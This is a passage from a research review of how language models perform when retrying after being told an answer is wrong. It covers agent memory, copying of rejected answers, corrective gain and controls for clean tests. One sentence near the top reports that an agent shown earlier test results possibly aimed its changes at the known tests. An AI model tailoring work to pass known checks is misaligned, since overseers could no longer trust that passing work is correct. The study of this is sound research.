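|---|---|---|---|---|
| NONE | 29.8 | – | – | – |
| HISTORY | 39.2 | +9.4 | −0.5 to +18.9 | +5.0 |
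| REFLECT | 37.2 | +7.2 | −2.3 to +17.4 | +7.2 |
| SIGNAL | 35.4 | +5.5 | −1.2 to +12.8 | +2.2 |
| BOTH | 39.8 | +9.9 | +1.5 to +19.1 | +2.8 |

All the differences are positive, but none is significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Three of the four gains are smaller under the stricter count. When the agent had seen earlier test results, its retries more often broke something else, possibly because it aimed its changes at the tests it knew about.

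None of the five conditions tells the agent only that it was wrong. Even SIGNAL, the shortest record of the failure, includes test details. A follow-up experiment came closer with a condition, NOTICE, which told the agent only that a previous attempt had failed the tests and that its workspace had been reset. Compared with new plain retries, NOTICE changed the success rate by +3.2 points for GPT-5.4 mini (−5.0 to +11.9) and by −7.1 points for the larger GPT-5.4 (−19.7 to +5.2).

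These figures cover only tasks on which the first attempt failed. The retry gain at two attempts is each figure multiplied by the share of first attempts that failed, which was 40% for the smaller model and 19% for the larger. That gives about +1.3 points for one model and −1.3 for the other, so there is no sign that the notice helps.

Retries with the transcript did better than retries with the notice, by 12.2 points for the smaller model (+4.2 to +20.0) and 16.5 points for the larger (0.0 to +33.0). Only the smaller model's gain is significant after correction. In the main experiment, 31% of plain retries ended without changing any source code, compared with 14% of retries with the transcript. The agent had only eight responses per attempt, so a record of what it had already looked at may simply have saved it some steps.

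The main experiment also shows how easily a small study can mislead. HISTORY led by 18.6 points after the first 46 tasks, a lead that looked significant, but trailed by 5.9 points on the remaining 29.

### Written lessons and longer memories

A lesson can also mislead every later attempt, which a study with one retry per failure would miss. In *VRL-Bench*, Bai, Miao and colleagues (2026) gave three models up to six trials at web-page tasks from MiniWoB and shopping tasks from WebShop. They compared retries without memory with three existing methods of writing lessons from failures: Reflexion, Dynamic Cheatsheet and ACE. The last two normally carry lessons from one task to another, so they adapted them to use only failures on the current task or kind of task. All methods shared the same first trial.

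| Solved within six trials (%) | No memory | Reflexion | Dynamic Cheatsheet | ACE | VEX² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniWoB, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 87.3 | 88.9 | 85.8 | 89.4 | 93.9 |
| MiniWoB, GPT-5.4 nano | 82.5 | 85.9 | 81.6 | 84.5 | 87.0 |
| MiniWoB, GLM-4.7-FlashX | 82.5 | 81.2 | 79.2 | 82.7 | 84.1 |
| WebShop, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 45.0 | 51.0 | 46.0 | 59.0 | 61.0 |
| WebShop, GPT-5.4 nano | 39.0 | 55.0 | 45.0 | 50.0 | 56.0 |
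| WebShop, GLM-4.7-FlashX | 50.0 | 46.0 | 39.0 | 45.0 | 58.0 |

None of the three existing methods beat memory-free retries in all six settings. The largest gain over memory-free retries was 16 points (+8 to +25), for Reflexion with GPT-5.4 nano on WebShop, and the largest loss was 11 points (−19 to −3), for Dynamic Cheatsheet with GLM on the same tasks.

VEX², a method that Bai and colleagues designed, did better in all six comparisons, and four of its intervals exclude zero. After each failure, the model lists several possible strategies and divides the remaining trials among them. In one shopping task, it assigned three trials to a different product, two to rechecking the options of the current one and none to repeating the failed purchase. This is similar to answer exclusion, but it works on strategies instead of exact answers. However, the model also sees a full record of each failed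 trial, and the method needs extra model calls that the comparison does not include.

In a separate experiment with GPT-4o mini, Bai and colleagues compared retries with and without the written lessons. On AlfWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, the agent repeated its last failed sequence of actions 38% of the time without the lessons and 11% with them. But avoiding an exact repeat was usually not enough, since only 137 of 704 changed sequences succeeded. As with long programs, there are many ways to fail, so ruling out one does little to improve the chance of success.

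*A-PROS* (Tabassum, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) reported a clearer benefit from memory. GPT-5 and GPT-4 each tried 47 competitive programming problems, with up to four submissions per problem. In one condition, the model kept the whole conversation. In the other, the software cleared the conversation before each retry, but the new prompt still described the latest failure and included advice from a second model.

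| Model | Solved, conversation kept (%) | Solved, conversation cleared (%) | Repeated errors, kept (%) | Repeated errors, cleared (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 40.4 | 29.8 | 11.8 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4 | 25.5 | 17.0 | 14.2 | 40.8 |

Keeping the conversation solved five more problems with GPT-5 and four more with GPT-4. Neither difference is statistically significant.

The drop in repeated errors is large, but it does not measure the repeat rate. Tabassum and colleagues counted an error as repeated when two submissions in a row got the same type of verdict, such as "wrong answer" or "time limit exceeded". Two entirely different programs can both give wrong answers, and a revision that changes the verdict from "wrong answer" to "time limit exceeded" is not necessarily closer to being right.

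The study also doesn't test fresh attempts. Even the cleared prompt describes the last failure, so the study compares a long memory with a short one. Both conditions might score below fresh attempts, so the result doesn't contradict the losses Li and Li found relative to starting again.

### From agents back to a chat

These agent experiments are weak evidence about a chat model that is told only "wrong". McFadyen and colleagues' results suggested that an outside verdict adds less when an agent can check its own work. The agents also receive records that contain much more than a verdict. In most of the robot and software conditions, the prompt left out the failed program, whereas in a chat the old answer stays in the conversation.

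The problem with the baseline still applies. Wording, old answers and failure notices each changed the success rate in at least one experiment, sometimes by more than the gains that studies of retries report. The size and direction of those changes depended on the model and the task, so there is no standard correction to subtract from an existing result such as Sonnet's.

The best evidence on the chat case comes from the failure notices in the proof and software experiments. These notices produced no clear gain for any of the four models. In both cases, though, the model could not see the failed attempt, so it had nothing to rule out or diagnose.

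### Controls for a clean test

A clean test would start from the same wrong first answers and vary one part of the retry at a time.

| Retry prompt | Compare with | What the difference measures |
|---|---|---|
| Original question | – | Baseline for pass@k |
| Question and retry wording | Original question | The wording |
| Question, retry wording and a notice that an earlier answer was wrong | Question and retry wording | The verdict when the old answer is hidden |
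| Question, retry wording and old answer | Question and retry wording | Seeing the old answer |
| Question, retry wording, old answer and "wrong" | The same prompt without "wrong" | The verdict when the old answer is visible |
| The full retry with a wrong answer to another question | The full retry | Whether it matters that the answer is the model's own |

Subtracting the score with only the original question from the score with the full retry gives the overall effect of the added conversation on a second attempt. Longer chats need separate runs because their histories diverge after the second answer.

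The hardest prompt to write is one that shows the old answer without a verdict, because asking for another answer suggests that the first was wrong. McFadyen and colleagues use a more neutral message, that the answer "has been saved". *Explore with Memory, Learn without It* (2026) also includes a condition that shows the previous response without a correctness signal, but it adds an instruction to correct the response, which hints that the response was wrong.

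The earlier answers should appear as the model's own replies, as they would in a real chat. Testing several wordings of the retry message would show whether a result depends on one phrase. The tasks should include short-answer questions, so that researchers can compare any gain with what ruling out earlier answers could add on its own.

Such a test also needs many more tasks than most of these studies used. Ye and colleagues calculate that detecting a 7-point gain in their setting would take about 106 to 210 tasks with at least one failed attempt, and they had 52. Running more retries on the same tasks would help less, because most of the variation in success came from differences between the failures.

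## Why models repeat answers they were told are wrong

Showing a model its own failed attempt often lowered its chance of success in Li and Li's Lean proofs and in Verma's coding tasks. One likely cause is that language models tend to copy text in their context, and in a chat the rejected answer stays there. The word "wrong" may make the model less likely to repeat that answer, but if the tendency to copy is stronger, a retry succeeds less often than a fresh attempt, and sequential success falls below pass@k.

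### An estimate from benchmark totals

Yang (2026), in *Why Retrying Fails*, tried to estimate this effect from published scores. In Yang's model, a task takes T steps, and an attempt succeeds only if every step does. The chance of an error at each step is ε₀ on the first attempt and a higher value, ε₁, whenever a failed attempt is in view. A first attempt therefore succeeds with chance p₀ = (1 − ε₀)^T, a retry succeeds with chance p₁ = (1 − ε₁)^T, and the chance of success within K attempts is

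1 − (1 − p₀)(1 − p₁)^(K − 1).

This has the same form as the repetition model, with p₁ in place of (1 − r)p.

Yang applied the formula to a coding agent from Verdent, which solved 76.1% of the real software bugs in SWE-bench Verified in one attempt and 81.2% within three. If every task had the same 76.1% chance on each attempt, three independent attempts would have solved 98.6%. Yang attributes the gap to failed attempts left in the context and infers that retries succeed only 11.3% of the time.

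The data do not support that inference. Yang chose p₁ to match the three-attempt score, so the close fit is automatic. The same calculation misses by even more for USEagent, another coding agent, which made each attempt without seeing its earlier failures. It solved 49.5% of tasks within five attempts, whereas the formula for independent attempts predicts 86.7%. Yang attributes that gap to differences in task difficulty, which could explain the Verdent scores equally well. If Verdent always solved 69.3% of the tasks, had a 50% chance per attempt on another 13.6% and never solved the rest, it would score 76.1% with one attempt and 81.2% with three, even if earlier failures did no harm.

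### Corrective gain

Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, directly measured the effect on the model's probabilities, using small models acting as agents. When an agent's action fails, the software usually adds the action and the error message to the transcript, then asks the model to continue.

Corrective gain is the log-probability of the failed action before the failure enters the transcript, minus its log-probability afterwards:

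G = log P(failed action | before) − log P(failed action | after).

The gain is positive if the model has become less likely to repeat the action and negative if it has become more likely to. A memoryless model has a gain of zero. Under answer exclusion, the gain is infinite because the probability of repeating the action drops to zero.

To separate copying from the effect of the error message, Gumaan used a third transcript, in which the same action is followed by a neutral message such as "Call recorded." This gives two parts:

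- copying part = log P(failed action | neutral message) − log P(failed action | before);
- message part = log P(failed action | failure message) − log P(failed action | neutral message).

The neutral terms cancel when the two parts are added, so their sum is −G.

For example, suppose the model answers 15 to the earlier puzzle, where the right answer is 12. The probabilities of its giving 15 again might be:

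| What the model sees | Probability of answering 15 |
|---|---|
| The question | 0.2 |
| The question, its answer of 15 and "answer recorded" | 0.5 |
| The question, its answer of 15 and "wrong" | 0.4 |

With natural logarithms, the copying part is ln(0.5/0.2) = 0.92 and the message part is ln(0.4/0.5) = −0.22. They add up to 0.69, so the corrective gain is −0.69. The word "wrong" lowered the chance of a repeat from 0.5 to 0.4, but this only partly offset the copying.

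If the other two answers keep their relative odds, the chance of answering 12 falls from 0.3 in a fresh chat to 0.225 in the retry. This is the repetition model with r = 0.25.

### Six small models

Gumaan tested six models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters. In the main experiment, the models had tools for simulated office tasks such as finding contacts and creating calendar events. Gumaan made each failing action by altering a correct one, for instance by renaming an argument or writing a date in the wrong format. Every model was therefore tested on the same kinds of mistake, whether or not it would have made them itself.

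Gumaan gave each model the text of the failed action and added up the log-probabilities of its tokens in each context, which required no sampling. The table gives the results in nats (natural-log units), where a rise of one nat multiplies a probability by about 2.7. The last column shows how often greedy decoding would reproduce the failed action exactly, which it never did before the failure was recorded.

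| Model | Corrective gain | Copying part | Message part | Exact repeats (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M | −23.9 | 21.7 | 2.2 | 43 |
| SmolLM2-360M | −18.6 | 16.1 | 2.5 | 41 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | −13.9 | 9.9 | 4.0 | 3 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | −21.5 | 18.3 | 2.8 | 0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | −12.4 | 9.4 | 3.3 | 0 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | −13.9 | 11.7 | 2.2 | 27 |

The gain was negative on 90% of test items for Qwen2.5, 94% for Qwen3 and 100% for the other four models. Copying accounted for 83% of the average effect. The error message also made repetition slightly more likely, perhaps because it repeated the names of the tool and the faulty argument.

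In a second experiment, three of the models repaired short Python programs. The message part was close to zero, but the gain was still strongly negative. In both experiments, recording the failure multiplied the probability of each token in the failed action by about 2.8 on average.

Copying also made the correct action more likely, because that action shares most of its text with the failed one. But the correct action's log-probability rose by only 4.3 nats on average, compared with 17.4 for the failed action. When Gumaan compared the correct action with three wrong ones, including the failed one, the failed action's share of the four actions' total probability rose from 6% to 54%.

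Effects this large cannot occur in an ordinary retry. A probability cannot exceed 1, so an average rise of 17.4 nats is possible only if the failed actions typically started with probabilities below one in 35 million. In a chat, the model has just given the rejected answer, so that answer was probably fairly likely already. If its probability was 0.5, copying can at most double it, a rise of 0.69 nats.

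### Changing the transcript

Gumaan then varied how the transcript recorded the failure, using two of the models, SmolLM2-135M and Qwen2.5-0.5B. Positive numbers mean the change made a repeat more likely than it was with the standard transcript.

| Change | Effect on repeating (nats) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Shorten the error message to a category | −0.28 | −0.68 to +0.11 |
| Add a hint to the error message | −0.20 | −0.48 to +0.08 |
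| Tell the model not to repeat failed calls | +0.07 | −0.07 to +0.21 |
| Quote the failed call in the error message | +0.71 | +0.45 to +0.97 |
| Show the same call failing three times | +4.03 | +3.60 to +4.48 |
| Replace the call with a description of the failure | −16.37 | −18.00 to −14.76 |
| Replace the call with only "attempt 1 failed" | −18.62 | −20.67 to −16.71 |

Rewording the message made almost no difference, but removing the failed call eliminated nearly all of the effect. The bare failure notice worked at least as well as the description, so the benefit came from removing the call.

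Gumaan also let Qwen2.5-0.5B choose its own actions on 24 office tasks, where it made its own mistakes. The model used greedy decoding and had up to six steps per task.

| Transcript | Tasks solved (%) | Failed actions that were exact repeats (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 42 | 31 |
| With an instruction not to repeat | 58 | 24 |
| Failed call replaced by a description | 33 | 16 |
| Failed step deleted | 33 | 80 |
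| Standard, with repeats blocked | 42 | 8 |

Deleting the failed step produced the most repeats because, with greedy decoding, a model that returns to its earlier prompt makes the same mistake again. This result is therefore not evidence against fresh attempts.

Blocking repeats of failed calls sharply reduced them, but the model didn't solve any more tasks. The software stopped the model from writing the last token of a failed call, so the model could still write everything before that token. In one task, the model kept the same faulty call and added pieces of the error message as an extra argument. Truly excluding the failed answer would also have made completely different actions more likely.

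By contrast, the instruction not to repeat raised the success rate by 17 points (interval +4 to +33) without clearly reducing repeats. Gumaan does not identify the reason, and 24 tasks are too few to determine it.

### Whether large models do the same

These results would carry over to a large chat model only if copying remained stronger than the effect of the word "wrong". Among the three SmolLM2 models, the gain became less negative as size increased, mainly because the part due to copying shrank. A line fitted to all six models reaches zero at about 38 billion parameters, but leaving out one model at a time puts that point between 20 and 79 billion. Gumaan warns against using the line as a prediction.

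To explain repeated answers, copying would also have to persist when a model reasons before answering. Gumaan's tests score the next action immediately, whereas many chat models now write out long reasoning first. That gives them a chance to find the error, or to reach a different answer before the old one has much influence.

In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 larger reasoning models problems with or without a wrong draft solution, and asked them to check any draft before solving the problem. The drafts came from strong open-weight models, so many were not the tested model's own work. The table averages the results on 60 problems from four maths contests. The researchers chose problems that those strong models sometimes solved and sometimes failed.

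| Model | Problem only (%) | With one wrong draft (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 86 | 83 | −3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 61 | 47 | −14 |
| Nemotron-32B | 76 | 62 | −14 |
| Qwen3-32B | 52 | 36 | −16 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51 | 18 | −33 |

The effect therefore extends well beyond the model sizes Gumaan tested, but the evidence for the strongest models is weak. GPT-5's score fell on three contests and rose slightly on the fourth. Gemini 3 Pro lost about 2 points, but six of its 12 printed scores are identical to Gemini 2.5 Pro's, possibly because of a copying error in the paper.

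The prompts in this table did not say that the draft was wrong. In a follow-up, Cheng and colleagues labelled the draft as incorrect and warned the models not to copy its answer. Scores were still well below those without a draft on every benchmark except MMLU, a general-knowledge test.

They also found that models copy the structure of wrong solutions as well as exact answers. In the Game of 24, a player combines four numbers to make 24, and the structure of each solution can be drawn as a tree. When models had seen a wrong draft, their solutions' trees were closer to the draft's than when they had not. A model can therefore avoid repeating a rejected answer but still keep the approach that produced it.

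Some models recovered better when they had several attempts with the same wrong draft in view. On the AIME 2024 problems, Nemotron-32B lost 16 points with a single attempt but only 6 when just one of five attempts had to be correct. GPT-OSS-120B lost about 22 points in both cases.

### Ten attempts with feedback

In *FEEDBACK FRICTION*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied a longer series of retries. They tested three Llama models and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with and without extended reasoning, on nine tasks covering contest maths, trivia, multiple-choice questions and multiplication. Each model had up to ten attempts and saw all its earlier answers and the feedback on them.

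The models received three types of feedback. The first was binary: "Your answer was incorrect. Please answer the question again." In the second, the model commented on its own mistake after seeing the correct answer. In the third, GPT-4.1 mini wrote the comments using the same information. The software hid the final answer if it appeared in a comment.

Even with GPT-4.1 mini's comments, every model's accuracy levelled off below what an ideal model would reach by using all the feedback. On AIME, the best models stayed 15 to 25 points below that accuracy. Another model classified the problems that the two versions of Claude left unsolved on four of the tasks. It attributed between 63% and 100% of them to Claude's failure to follow the feedback, depending on the task and version.

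Jiang and colleagues tested binary feedback only on the Llama models. Llama 4 Maverick solved 73.3% of AIME problems and 96.5% of GPQA's four-option science questions when it received GPT-4.1 mini's comments, compared with about 47% and 86% when it received binary feedback.

The GPQA result, like UFO's results on multiple-choice questions, is well below what a model would score by ruling out each option it was told was wrong. Even ten random guesses, with repeats allowed, would include the right option 94% of the time. Jiang and colleagues report that models often stuck to one or two options.

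These results do not measure the gain from retrying, because the Llama models ran at temperature 0 and there was no comparison with ten varied fresh attempts.

### Forcing a new answer

Jiang and colleagues tried two remedies on the Llama 4 models, using the detailed comments. The first was to raise the temperature by 0.15 after each failure, which helped very little. The answers became more varied, but there were too many possible wrong answers for variety alone to produce the right one.

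The second remedy combined the rising temperature with forced rejection. At each turn, the model generated 25 answers, and the software removed any final answer that the checker had already rejected. It then submitted one of the remaining answers at random. If none remained, it submitted one of the original 25.

Forced rejection, which filters out answers already marked wrong, improved results on both multiple-choice and open-ended tasks compared with raising the temperature alone. The filter would have had no effect if the models had already been excluding those answers, so they must have been using some attempts to repeat them. The models still scored below the ceiling, so repetition was only part of the problem.

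The filter cannot exclude an answer if the model produces nothing else. In the earlier misconception example, where the model gives one wrong answer 98% of the time, always excluding that answer would make the next attempt right half the time. If the rejection doesn't change the model's probabilities, there is a 60% chance that all 25 samples repeat the common answer, so the next submission is right only about 20% of the time.

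The conference version of *FEEDBACK FRICTION* reports that models resist correction most on the questions where they are most confident, as measured by how little their answers vary in meaning. Ruling out rejected answers could help most on these same questions. UFO addresses repetition during training by penalizing repeated answers.

### When the old answer should help

Keeping a rejected answer in the context should help when the model can find the error in it, such as a bug in a program or a mistake in a calculation with its working shown. It should hurt when nothing in the answer shows why it failed, as with a half-remembered date or a proof the model cannot check, because the model can still copy it.

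The repetition model can be extended to show how often the model must find the error. Let d be the chance that it does so, and s its chance of success when it does. Otherwise, it succeeds with chance (1 − r)p, as before. The retry is better than a fresh attempt if

ds + (1 − d)(1 − r)p > p.

With p = 0.3, r = 0.25 and s = 0.6, the model has to find the error more than 20% of the time for a retry to beat a fresh sample. If copying is stronger, with r = 0.5, the threshold rises to a third. These thresholds may help explain why Sonnet 4.6, which never resubmitted an unchanged program, gained from retries while many smaller models lost.

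Recognising that a draft is wrong does not always stop it from lowering a model's accuracy. Cheng and colleagues found that when the Nemotron models correctly judged the draft to be wrong, they recovered much of their lost accuracy and sometimes did better than without a draft, but GPT-OSS-20B still did much worse even when it had judged the draft correctly.

When a rejected answer contains nothing that would help the model find its mistake, software could keep the list of rejected answers outside the chat. It would ask the original question in a fresh chat each time and send an answer to the checker only if it isn't already on the list. This would prevent repeated wrong submissions without giving the model anything to copy, though the model would generate some answers that are never submitted. Jiang and colleagues' design was similar, but their models could still see the rejected answers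 while generating new ones.
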